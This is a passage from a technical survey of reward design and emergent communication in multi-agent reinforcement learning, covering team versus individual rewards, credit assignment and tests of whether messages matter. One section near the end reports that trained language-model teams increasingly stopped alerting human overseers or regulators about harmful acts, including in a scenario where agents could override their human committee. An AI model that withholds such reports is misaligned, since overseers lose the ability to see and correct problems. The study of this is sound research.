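Similar collapses under individual rewards had occurred earlier with much smaller networks. In the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues, the pool holds up to five of each item type, and each agent privately values each type at 0 to 10 points. The agents take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns varies between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first agent learned to wait and force a lopsided offer on the other at the end.

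Cao and colleagues could open or close the proposal channel and the symbol channel separately, replacing the contents of a closed channel with a fixed dummy symbol. Opening the symbol channel alone raised the joint reward only for pairs trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, from 95% to 99% of the maximum.

The team-reward agents communicated more than one would infer from the 4-point gap. Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess each agent's private values from the messages. It guessed the second mover's values correctly 81% of the time and the first mover's 26%, where chance was 20%, so the second mover had become the speaker and the first mover the listener. For selfish pairs, the same classifier got 25% and 21%.

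The classifier's accuracy on selfish pairs also gave a misleading impression of rich communication. It predicted the accepted proposal 94% of the time from their messages and the item pool, but it did just as well from the item pool alone, because these agents asked for everything on every turn.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* varies how much the interests of a sender and a receiver conflict. The sender sees its own target, a point on a circle, and sends a message to the receiver, which then picks a point. Each agent loses reward in proportion to the distance from that point to its own target, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's. At 0° the agents have the same target, while at 180° moving the chosen point a degree closer to one target moves it a degree farther from the other.

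The sender's incentive to be honest depends on the angle between its target and the receiver's. A receiver that guesses blindly misses the sender's target by 90° on average. A receiver that learns the sender's target exactly goes to its own target, so it misses the sender's by the angle between the two. Full honesty therefore helps the sender when that angle is below 90° and hurts it when the angle is larger. In training, communication shrank as the angle grew and was negligible from 120°. This matches the 90° threshold only roughly, which is reasonable because a sender can also reveal part of what it knows.

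The same work returned to the negotiation game and concluded that communication emerges there only if it benefits both agents. After a slight change to the game, selfish agents learned to communicate. So the earlier failure came partly from the game, and a designer can sometimes make messages worthwhile by changing the task instead of the reward.

Cao and colleagues had suspected another cause. Their agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner who had sent false messages.

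Partial conflict also makes the meaning of messages unstable. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can, at equilibrium, reveal only a coarse range containing the truth. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies reinforcement learners in this game and finds that they do not settle on any of these equilibria when their interests conflict. Because the agents keep exploring, the receiver never interprets a message quite as the equilibrium requires. The sender adjusts, and the policies can cycle. A test at the end of training would capture only one point in such a cycle, so it is better to test several saved versions of the model.

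### Silence under a shared goal

A reward for the group's result doesn't guarantee that agents send messages either. In *CollabBench* (2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters does household chores, such as fetching items for a table, with a larger model that plays a human with one of many personality profiles. Sending a message uses a time step. The full training reward combines a score for the joint task with a bonus at each step. Part of the bonus is a fixed amount for sending a message, and another part comes from a language model that judges how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent is.

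When the agent was trained without the bonus, on the task score alone, its message rate fell quickly towards zero. *CollabBench* calls such agents "silent executors". They also needed fewer steps. In one of the two player roles, the silent model averaged 58.4 steps, compared with 71.6 for the model trained with the full reward and 84.5 for the untrained model.

If speed is the only objective, silence was the right thing to learn, because by the sender's calculation each message took the pair one step and saved less than one. In a study with 15 human participants, however, people rated the silent agent clearly lower on trustfulness and empathy and described it as efficient but cold. The task score did not measure something the designers wanted, and choosing between team and individual rewards would not have fixed that.

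The bonus may not be the only thing that kept the agent talking. The agent also communicated much less when it trained with a partner that had no personality profile, so having a partner who needs answers probably matters too. Part of the bonus rewards the agent simply for sending messages, so a high message count in the full version is not evidence that the messages were useful.

Agents with a team reward can also fail to communicate even when messages would help them a great deal. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trap in which the speaker sends random symbols, the listener ignores them, and neither gains by changing alone. If the speaker's messages become slightly more informative, this often doesn't help, because a listener with one clearly best action should still ignore messages that are nearly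 random. Many training algorithms also reward varied behaviour to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards randomness.

Eccles and colleagues add two temporary incentives to get agents communicating. One encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations, and the other encourages the listener to act differently on different messages. They tested both on a task in which two agents must add two handwritten digits, each seeing only one, and on a gridworld treasure hunt. Agents with the incentives learned to communicate more consistently and scored better in the treasure hunt. The incentives only get agents to use the channel. Most ways of varying messages or reacting to them don't help with the task, so the agents still have to learn a useful code from the ordinary reward.

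When agents stop sending messages, the designer therefore has to work out whether the reward favours silence, messages really aren't useful enough to justify sending, or the agents never discovered how to use the channel.

### Tests to run on the messages

The easiest check is to log who sends and who reads first, then compute the share of agents that never send, the share that read before their first send, and how evenly sending is spread across agents. In the number task, these measures showed the social dilemma long before training ended.

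The total number of messages is a poor measure of whether all the agents are talking and whether their messages help. Teams with individual rewards sent more messages than teams with a shared reward, but a few agents sent most of them. In the maze, teams trained from the base model went from 1.5 to 9.8 messages per 100 moves, but this rate had almost no relation to success. Late in training, their messages included empty appeals such as "Let's work together to find the exit."

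#### Remove the messages

A designer can test how much a trained team depends on messages by closing its communication channel. To find out what messages add over the best silent strategy, the designer can compare the original team with a second team trained without a channel.

In the maze study, the team without messages started from the model that had learned from communicating explorers. It barely improved when trained without messages and ended 19 points below the communicating team. Without messages to divide the branches, its agents tended to take the first door on the list. The solo agents, which had learned from the start to search alone, spread almost evenly over the three doors. Four of them came within about 9 points of the communicating team, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Messages therefore add closer to 9 points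 than 19 in this task.

It is also useful to record how the team fails without messages, because the failures show what the messages helped the agents do. *MECoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work together in simulated physical environments, removed communication from its teams. In tasks done side by side, the agents generally got in each other's way more often. In tasks done in sequence, they failed much more often to hand objects over.

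Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, ran similar removal experiments in a survival game and found that communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. They also score joint achievements separately from ordinary ones. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 earned similar shares of the ordinary reward (13.8% and 11.8%) but very different shares of the coordination reward (17.5% and 4.2%), a difference that a single score would have mostly hidden.

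#### Swap the messages

A network that has always received messages may behave strangely when they are removed, so the drop in performance is weak evidence of what the messages meant. Swapping avoids this problem by replacing each message with a real one from another episode, so the receiver still gets normal input but the information is wrong.

In the number task, the swap might replace A's true message, "my number is forty-two," with "my number is seventy." If B is listening, its list should include 70. If the list doesn't change, B was guessing or ignoring the message. In the search example, a false report that the target is on the third floor should send B there.

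#### Check that messages change what receivers do

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents that only appeared to communicate. Their messages gave information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent or the environment. An analyst who looked only at the senders would have concluded that the agents were communicating.

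The two halves of communication therefore need separate measurements. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do. A common measure is mutual information,

information in the message = (uncertainty about the message overall) − (uncertainty about it once the sender's situation is known).

Suppose searcher A sends "found" half the time and "nothing yet" the other half. An observer who doesn't know A's situation has one bit of uncertainty about which message A will send. If A's situation determines the message, learning the situation removes that uncertainty, so the message carries one bit of information. If A picks at random, learning the situation leaves the uncertainty at one bit, so the message carries no information.

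Positive listening means that a receiver acts differently because of the messages. Eccles and colleagues measure it by comparing the receiver's action probabilities with those of a second policy that gets the same observations but zeros in place of all messages. They train this second policy to match the receiver's policy, so it estimates how the receiver behaves on average over the messages it might have got. Suppose B can turn left or right, and turns left with probability 0.9 after hearing from A, while the second policy turns left with probability 0.5. The probabilities differ by 0.4 for each action, which gives a total score of 0.8. A receiver that ignores its messages scores 0.

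A receiver can have a high listening score without being better off. *Emergent Communication under Competition* separates communication from manipulation, in which a sender steers the receiver for its own benefit. So the designer should also remove the messages and check whether the receiver's own return falls.

Honest agents can mislead too. In the maze, agents sometimes reported that a branch was exhausted after seeing half of it or less, and 13% of those reports were about the branch with the exit. Teams in which an agent read such a false report solved 61% of their mazes, while other teams solved 89%. Agents that believed these reports would still have scored well on listening.

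#### Find out which side is failing

Eccles and colleagues also offer a way to tell whether the speaker or the listener is holding the team back. It uses two quantities:

- what the best possible listener could earn with the current speaker's messages, minus what it could earn without any
- what the best possible speaker could earn with the current listener, minus what random messages would earn

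In the digit task, a listener that hears nothing knows only its own digit, so it guesses the sum correctly about one time in ten. If the speaker names its digit reliably, a perfect listener is always right, so the possible gain is 0.9. If the speaker sends noise, the possible gain is 0, and training the listener longer would not help.

When the listener's possible gain is high but the team still scores poorly, the messages are good and the listener hasn't learned to use them. When the speaker's possible gain is high, the listener already responds to messages, but the speaker either hasn't learned to send the right ones or has a reason not to. The message's expected value to the speaker distinguishes these two cases. If it is clearly positive, the speaker needs more exploration or a signalling incentive, and if it is zero or negative, the reward needs to change.

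In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues could compute the best speaker and listener exactly. In larger tasks, a designer can approximate them by freezing one agent and training a new partner against it, which takes an extra training run for each side.

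## Training every agent on one team reward

When agents stop communicating because their individual rewards favour silence, the simplest fix is to give every agent the same reward, so that any message that helps the team also raises its sender's reward. The designer still has to decide how to combine the agents' results into one number and what to compare that number with. A shared reward also makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed, and this credit assignment problem gets worse as the team grows.

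### Sum, mean or best outcome

Suppose four agents each submit an answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and two are right. The sum of their scores is 2, the mean is 0.5 and the highest is 1. Jha and colleagues used the highest score as the team reward, arguing that a sum favours large teams and a mean rewards solving alone.

The objection to the sum depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward. In a team of four, the sum is always four times the mean, and its spread across attempts is also four times as large. The algorithm of Jha and colleagues divides by that spread, so the sum and the mean would produce the same updates at a fixed team size. The choice matters when the algorithm doesn't divide by the spread or compares teams of different sizes.

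General Reasoning, the company that trained the agent teams in *Avalon-M1*, adds up the rewards collected by all the agents in a team. Many of these rewards measure progress on one shared product, such as the proportion of tests that a program passes, so extra agents don't raise the sum unless the team gets more done. General Reasoning even added a penalty for teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed.

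The choice between the mean and the best outcome as the team reward affects which messages raise it. Suppose one agent has the answer and tells three teammates who would otherwise have failed. The mean rises from 0.25 to 1, while the best outcome stays at 1. Under the mean, agents gain by spreading and defending an answer after one of them has solved the problem, which is the arguing that Jha and colleagues wanted to avoid. Under the best outcome, a message raises the expected reward only if it makes a first success more likely.

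The best-outcome rule has a weakness too, because one agent's success makes a difference only when all its teammates fail. If each agent succeeds independently 30% of the time, an agent's own success raises the team reward by these amounts on average:

| Team reward | Team of 4 | Team of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best outcome | 0.34 | 0.005 |

In the team of sixteen, a given agent's success decides the result only about once in 200 attempts, so its reward depends almost entirely on what the other agents do.

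Sometimes agreement is itself the goal, for instance when several reviewers have to approve the same answer. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, trained four small language models that answer science questions one after another, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. Their team reward blends two scores:

team reward = α × individual correctness + (1 − α) × correct consensus.

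When α = 0, the team earns its reward by agreeing on the right answer, so an agent that is already right still gains by convincing the others.

### What to compare the reward with

A team reward of 1 is better than expected on a hard problem but routine on an easy one, so Jha and colleagues compare each team's reward with the average over eight attempts at the same problem. If they had instead used a single average over all problems, and teams nearly always solved half of them and nearly always failed the other half, the baseline would be about 0.5. The update would then reinforce almost everything the teams wrote on the easy problems and discourage almost everything on the hard ones.

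An algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem learns nothing when all the attempts score the same. In the number-pooling task, the untrained model solved under 2% of the problems. At 2%, all eight teams fail about 85% of the time (0.98 to the eighth power), so the algorithm could learn from only about five of the 32 problems in an early update. General Reasoning compared sixteen attempts at each task, which at the same success rate would reduce the share of groups in which every attempt fails to about 72%.

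The other common baseline is a value function, a second network that learns to predict the return from the current situation. Agents need it only during training, so its input can include information that no agent has when it acts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tests how much this extra information helps by comparing two versions of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. MAPPO's value function receives information about the whole game, while IPPO's receives only what the agent itself sees. Both use a shared reward.

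One of their tests was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players the versions scored about the same, 23.89 for MAPPO and 24.00 for IPPO. With five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75, so the better-informed baseline helped more with five players than with two.

### How teammates drown out one agent's contribution

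Credit assignment gets harder in larger teams, as a small calculation shows. Each of *N* agents starts by choosing at random between a good action, which adds 1 to the team's total, and a bad one, which adds 0.

Agent A's choice changes the total by 1. Each teammate's random choice adds a variance of 0.25, so with *N* agents, the teammates together add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(*N* − 1). With 101 agents, the standard deviation is 5, five times A's own effect.

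A can still learn by averaging. If it plays *m* episodes, half with each action, and compares the two average totals, the standard error of the difference is √(*N* − 1) / √*m*. The true difference of 1 is twice that error when *m* = 4(*N* − 1).

| Team size | A's effect on the total | Noise from teammates | Episodes A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
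| 101 | 1 | 5 | 400 |

Using the mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because it divides A's effect and the noise by the same number. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives the general form for policy gradients:

variance of an agent's update ≈ own noise + (*N* − 1) × noise per teammate.

To keep the error constant, the designer has to collect data in proportion to the size of the team.

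In 2005, Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that a cleverer algorithm cannot escape this in general if it sees only the team's reward. In their problem, each of *n* agents has one right action and one wrong action, and the algorithm sees only the average result. That average can take *n* + 1 values, so *m* trials can produce at most (*n* + 1) to the power *m* different records. The algorithm outputs one policy per record, but there are 2 to the power *n* ways to assign the right actions. With too few trials, there are too few records to lead to a good policy for every assignment. The minimum is roughly

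trials ≥ 0.32*n* / log(*n* + 1).

Bagnell and Ng use the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one overall score per day. The formula gives about 2,800 days, while they put it on the order of 100,000 because they leave out the logarithm. If the algorithm also receives each light's own result, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of *n*, provided each agent directly affects only a few neighbours.

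The algorithm in the proof doesn't require selfish agents, because it uses the local results as information and still picks the policy with the highest team total. Bagnell and Ng also tried selfish learning, where agents that keep a computer network running maximise only the rewards in their own neighbourhood. These agents learned much faster than agents trained on the global reward, but they had no guarantee of reaching the best joint policy.

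#### Noise that drifts as teammates learn

Teammates' contributions also change over time. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, put ten agents in a gridworld where they could not get in one another's way, and gave each agent the sum of all ten rewards. About half of the ordinary Q-learners found the best route early. When the rest caught up, the early learners' performance dropped sharply, which Chang and colleagues describe as unlearning their good behaviour.

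An agent can unlearn a good move when its teammates improve. For example, it may have learned to value the move at 20 while its teammates earned nothing, and they now earn 30 per step between them. If it bumps into a wall, which carries a penalty of 1, the team reward is 29, so bumping into walls looks better than the good move until it tries that move again.

Chang and colleagues had each agent treat the team reward as the sum of its own reward, which is fixed for each location, and a slowly drifting remainder. The agent separates the two with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy readings. Most agents then quickly settled on the best policy, while three of the ten settled on a slightly worse one.

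When agents communicate, the filter would put most of what a teammate earns thanks to A's message into the remainder that A learns to ignore. The agents would again be trained on almost purely individual rewards, with the same reason to stay silent.

#### What sharing teaches

Sharing rewards can give an agent a reason to help its teammates earn, and such a filter removes this benefit. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) analyses a world with two rooms. Visiting the first room earns nothing, but it makes a reward *r* available in the second. An agent on its own gets 0 for the visit. If *n* agents share their rewards equally, it gets at least *r*/*n* whenever a teammate is collecting in the second room, and a larger team makes it more likely that a teammate is there. The agents in the paper could not communicate, but sending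 a useful message is the same kind of action, because it earns nothing itself and lets someone else earn.

Once a team grows past a certain size, each agent's reward also barely depends on what that agent does. Radke and colleagues found that large teams could do worse than small ones for this reason. A designer with many agents can therefore divide them into smaller teams that each share a reward.

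### The lazy agent

A team reward can also teach one agent to do nothing, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, a two-player football team is rewarded for goals, and one player has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so it learns not to shoot.

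Suppose the stronger player scores from 40% of chances and the weaker from 10%. Each shot by the weaker player returns 0.1 on average from a chance that would be worth 0.4 to the stronger player, so the update makes that shot less likely. The reward correctly measures the value of each shot, but the weaker player gets no more practice, and the team never finds out how well it would do with two good scorers.

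A lazy agent stops trying because its clumsy attempts lower the reward that all the agents share. A sender can stop sending messages for the same reason if receivers misread its early ones. This differs from free riding, in which an agent gains by leaving work or information to others.

In Sunehag and colleagues' experiments, the problem appeared when one central learner controlled both agents. It also appeared between agents with separate networks in Fetch, where two agents carry items back through a single narrow corridor. Giving both agents the same network weights helped, since each then benefits from what the other learns. With shared weights and a label for each agent's role, they learned this version of Fetch perfectly. But shared weights caused trouble in a task where one agent earned ten times as much as the other for the same item.

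### Recovering credit while the reward stays shared

Sunehag and colleagues' main remedy is value decomposition. Each agent has a network that estimates a value from what that agent has seen and done. During training the algorithm adds the estimates together and corrects the sum towards the team's return:

estimated team return = value of A's action + value of B's action.

The algorithm gets no direct information about each agent's contribution, but only some ways of splitting the return fit the results of many episodes. If the team scores 1 whenever A reaches the target and 0 whenever A doesn't, whether B wanders or waits, the split has to give A's arrival a value of 1 and B's wandering a value of 0. After training, each agent picks its own highest-valued action.

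Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on seven two-player tasks with ten runs each. Agents trained this way did much better than agents that each learned directly from the team reward, and better than central control. In Fetch, each agent's value estimate rose just before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the rewards did not show which agent had earned them.

#### When a sum cannot describe the credit

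An additive split fails when the value depends on the combination of two actions, as it often does with a message and the response to it. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents each choose one of four actions. The second agent sees the first one's choice, and the team gets +1 if the two choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Neither choice has any value alone, much like in the bit-passing example, where RIAL's sender learned nothing.

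Regret is the reward a team misses out on during training. Additive credit gave a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 of plain team reward. Adding a term for every pair of choices lowered regret to 0.084. So additive credit can be worse than no credit method for agents whose messages matter only in combination with what the receiver does.

#### Counterfactual baselines

The other well-known method compares what an agent did with what it might have done. COMA, a 2018 system, trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of the whole team's joint action. An agent's credit is

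value of the joint action − average value over the agent's own options, with teammates' actions held fixed.

The average weights each option by how often the agent chooses it. Suppose A reports the target's floor and the critic estimates the value at 0.9. If A had stayed silent while B made the same move, the value would have been 0.3. If A reports half the time, its baseline is 0.6 and its credit for the report is +0.3. If no alternative move by B would have changed the value, B's credit is 0.

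The agents still share one reward. The baseline is the same whichever option A picked, so subtracting it doesn't change which option is best for A, and A still gains by helping the team. The critic is the difficult part because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, four agents have 625 joint actions and sixteen have about 150 billion.

Deshmukh and colleagues do without a critic in teams whose agents act in a fixed order. They fit a regression to the team rewards in a batch and use it to estimate two effects for each agent: the direct effect of its action and the effect of that action on what later agents do. A message affects the team reward mostly through what later agents do. A version without the second effect did as well or slightly better when later agents barely responded to earlier ones, but the full version did better when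 they responded strongly.

#### Credit under different team rewards

On the science questions, Deshmukh and colleagues compared their method with plain team reward, which gives every agent the same credit, at three settings of α. Each score is an average over ten questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Team reward | Average during training, plain | Average during training, COSAC | Final, plain | Final, COSAC |
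|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus (α = 0) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal blend (α = 0.5) | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness (α = 1) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Separate credit helped more when the reward depended on agreement, and least when each agent could earn its part alone. The final scores at α = 1 are too close to rank from ten questions.

They also trained a coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, where the only reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. Separate credit cut the reward missed during training by 61%, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement. The two methods ended at the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so separate credit mainly made learning faster here.

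### How well the plain team reward does

Yu and colleagues gave a strong reply to the idea that a team reward needs such methods. They trained PPO agents on the shared reward alone in StarCraft battles, and compared them with QMix, a descendant of value decomposition that learns how to combine the agents' values. They tuned the methods with equally large searches and report the median win rate over six runs. Four of the 23 battles show how team size mattered:

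| Own units against enemy units | MAPPO | IPPO | QMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| 10 against 11 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| 25 against 25 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 27 against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

Both PPO versions at least matched QMix in most battles. MAPPO did as well as or better than RODE, a more specialised method, in 10 of 14 battles with the same amount of training data. The agents in these battles could not communicate, but two smaller tests required one agent to inform another, and MAPPO performed about as well as QMix in those.

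Sharing one network is probably why the 25 agents didn't struggle with one reward, even though the calculation above suggests they should have. Suppose all the agents share a network and have the same good action. When more than half of them choose it, the total is above average, and their updates push the network towards that action. The number of episodes needed then stops growing with the team. This doesn't happen in Bagnell and Ng's worst case, which picks each agent's right action at random. Teams of identical language models should also benefit from sharing a network, though less when the agents have to do different things.

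In newer results, separate credit starts to help somewhere between four and ten agents. In a simulated task with known rewards, Deshmukh and colleagues found that with sixteen agents, the credit from plain team reward had 30 times the error of the credit from their method. The effect on learning was much smaller. Plain team reward had slightly lower regret with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), the methods were level with four, and their method had 18% lower regret with ten (0.102 against 0.125).

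*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It estimates each agent's credit from how the team would have done without that agent. The estimate had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. A less noisy hybrid signal did not improve training with three agents, but with nine, agents trained on separate credit learned faster than those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

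### One advantage for up to nine language-model agents

General Reasoning applied the plain team reward to much longer and more varied work. It fine-tuned an open 120-billion-parameter model on 38,374 examples, then ran 200 reinforcement learning updates across 147 environments that included software projects, trading and research. One agent, the chief executive, reads the task, writes a plan and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. They can post in channels, send direct messages, share files and open a teammate's full working record.

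As in the method of Jha and colleagues, the algorithm compares the team's reward with the rewards from other attempts at the same task and uses the result as the advantage for every token the team wrote.

General Reasoning used batches of 200 tasks, later up to 900, with sixteen attempts at each, to average out the noise. Each attempt also had a deadline, so that working in parallel could earn a higher reward.

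#### How much the teams gained

The average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% after reinforcement learning, with gains on 12 of them. This average includes a single agent as well as teams with up to two, four and eight hires, so part of the rise comes from the model getting better at working alone. After training, the team with up to eight hires beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Two other models that General Reasoning had not trained for this set-up scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower as teams than alone.

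A team also writes far more text than one agent, so General Reasoning added two controls. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the second, eight agents worked separately, and another copy of the model chose among their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with eight hires | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
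| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the agent with matched tokens achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Across the 14 benchmarks with this control, the team beat the eight separate agents by less than a point on average. Communication added little accuracy on average, although it clearly helped where agents had to divide the work and combine the results. The larger benefit was speed. General Reasoning estimates that the team took about a third as long as the long-thinking agent and just over half as long as the separate agents.

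The agents learned to work for one another. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. However, teams that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average on the same task.

General Reasoning did not compare its single advantage with any method that gives agents separate credit, or with a single agent trained on the same computing budget. Jha and colleagues also point out the missing single-agent comparison. The results show that a team of nine can improve when every agent gets the same advantage, but not how much better another method would have done. General Reasoning doubts that the recipe alone would scale to hundreds of agents, because long episodes, many agents and a wide mix of tasks all add noise.

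#### Cooperation outside the team reward

The habits learned under the team reward did not carry over reliably to situations without it. General Reasoning tested the model during training in games where each agent had its own payoff. In a stag hunt, where a risky joint choice pays everyone more than a safe solitary one, the share of agents choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents mostly cited uncertainty about what the others would do. In a public goods game, agents first contributed 81% of what they had, but this fell to 31% before recovering to about half. Contributions stayed above 90% when agents could punish one another.

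Three further scenarios tested whether agents would report a problem to people outside the team. The agents almost always refused to take part in the harmful act itself, but their reporting changed:

- When agents could override the human committee in charge of them, every group reported a concern at update 50. From update 100 on, at most 7% did.
- When teammates pressed them to join a cyberattack, an agent alerted the evaluators in 77% of groups at update 50 and in none by the end.
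- When a company asked engineers to sign a falsified safety report, 68% also told the regulator at update 50. This fell below 40%, returned to 68% and ended at 53%, with no significant net change.

General Reasoning suspects that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but its experiments do not isolate the cause. They include no matched single-agent run, so they cannot show whether the team reward caused the drop or whether any long reinforcement learning run would have.

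The calculation of what a message is worth makes the suspicion plausible. A report to a regulator raises no teammate's reward, so δ is 0, and the time it takes lowers the whole team's reward. No mixing weight can make it worth sending. The recovery in the third scenario fits this explanation less well. General Reasoning plans to try rewarding outside reports directly.

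## Writing individual rewards that depend on the group

A team reward gives every agent a reason to share what it knows, but in a large team each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others did. The designer can instead give each agent its own reward that also depends on the group. These rewards differ in how reliably an agent gains when the team gains, and in how much noise teammates' actions add.

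### Four formulas

Write *r*ᵢ for agent *i*'s own result, *G* for the team's total and *N* for the number of agents. A headcount bonus adds a fixed amount *b* for each teammate in the same place:

reward = *r*ᵢ + *b* × (number of teammates at the same target).

IC3Net's cooperative predators have this reward with *b* = 0.05. In the same notation, the mixed reward from the earlier sections is

reward = (1 − *w*) × *r*ᵢ + *w* × *G*/*N*.

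The mixed reward treats all teammates alike. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, instead let a teammate's result count for less the further away it is:

reward = sum over all agents *j* of α^*d*(*i*, *j*) × *r*ⱼ.

Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of network links between the two agents, and α, the spatial discount factor, is between 0 and 1. An agent's own result counts in full, a neighbour's result is multiplied by α, and the result of an agent two links away is multiplied by α². At α = 0 the reward is purely individual, and at α = 1 every agent gets the team total.

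The difference reward starts from the team total and subtracts what the team would have had without this agent's action:

reward = *G* − (*G* with agent *i*'s action removed).

"Removed" means replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) call this reward the "wonderful life utility" in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. The name comes from the Frank Capra film, because computing the reward is close to asking how the world would have turned out if the agent had never existed.

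### Alignment and sensitivity

Wolpert and his co-authors, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, also proposed two properties to check in any such formula. Alignment, which they call being "factored", compares two situations that differ only in what agent *i* does. The reward is aligned if agent *i* does at least as well in one of them exactly when the team does too. Sensitivity, which they call "learnability", is a ratio:

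sensitivity = (change in *i*'s reward when *i* changes its behaviour) / (change in *i*'s reward when everyone else changes theirs).

A team reward is always aligned, since the agent's reward and the team's total are the same number. Its sensitivity is usually poor because, as the last section explained, the effects of the other agents obscure the effect of any one agent.

Wolpert and colleagues point out that individual rewards can add up to the team total without being aligned, and a small example shows why.

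Twelve searchers work in four buildings, three to a building. Each building holds a large find worth 6 and a small one worth 1. The team total counts a find once if anyone reaches it. The searchers who reach a find split its value equally, so their individual rewards add up to the team total. Searchers A, B and C share a building, and B and C are heading for the large find. If A joins them, each of the three gets 2 and the building yields 6. If A goes to the small find, A gets 1, B and C get 3 each, and the building yields 7. A therefore gets a higher reward by joining B and C, even though the team total is higher if A takes the small find.

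B is one link from A, C is two links away, and the nine searchers in the other buildings are five links away. To gauge sensitivity, suppose those nine choose between their two finds at random. Their combined total then varies with a standard deviation of about 3.4.

| A's reward | Change for A if it takes the small find | Spread caused by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Own share only | −1 | 0 |
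| Headcount bonus, 0.5 per teammate | −2 | 0 |
| Mixed reward, *w* = 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| Neighbour share, α = 0.8 | +0.44 | 1.1 |
| Team total | +1 | 3.4 |
| Difference reward | +1 | 0 |

The headcount bonus does worst because it rewards A for crowding. It works well when the team gains from each extra arrival, for instance if the target is too heavy for one searcher to lift, but it is unsuitable for tasks where agents need to spread out.

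The mixed reward steers A toward the small find only when *w* is above 12/13, or about 0.92, and at those weights most of the noise has returned. At *w* = 0.95, A gains 0.03 with a spread of 0.27, a worse ratio of gain to spread than with the plain team total.

The neighbour share does better here. It favours the right action when α is above 0.62, and at 0.8 its ratio of gain to spread is 0.39, compared with 0.29 for the team total. But it isn't aligned in every case. If the small find were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the team would still be better off if A took it, but A would lose 0.06 by doing so.

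The difference reward is always aligned. The amount it subtracts depends only on what the other agents do, so it is the same for all of A's options and cannot change which one is best. It also removes noise from the other buildings, because their finds appear in both totals and cancel. A's reward can still depend on its teammates. For example, if B had already gone to the small find, A would get no reward for going there too. Some dependence like this is unavoidable, since the value of a move to the team often depends on what others are doing. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states the general result that a group of agents cannot usually have rewards that are both aligned and perfectly sensitive for every agent.

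The same work describes a variant that subtracts the team's value for the agent's average action instead of the team's value without the agent. This variant is more sensitive but harder to compute. COMA, the method with a critic from the last section, assigns credit in this form.

### A crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors contributes

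*x* × e^(−*x*/6)

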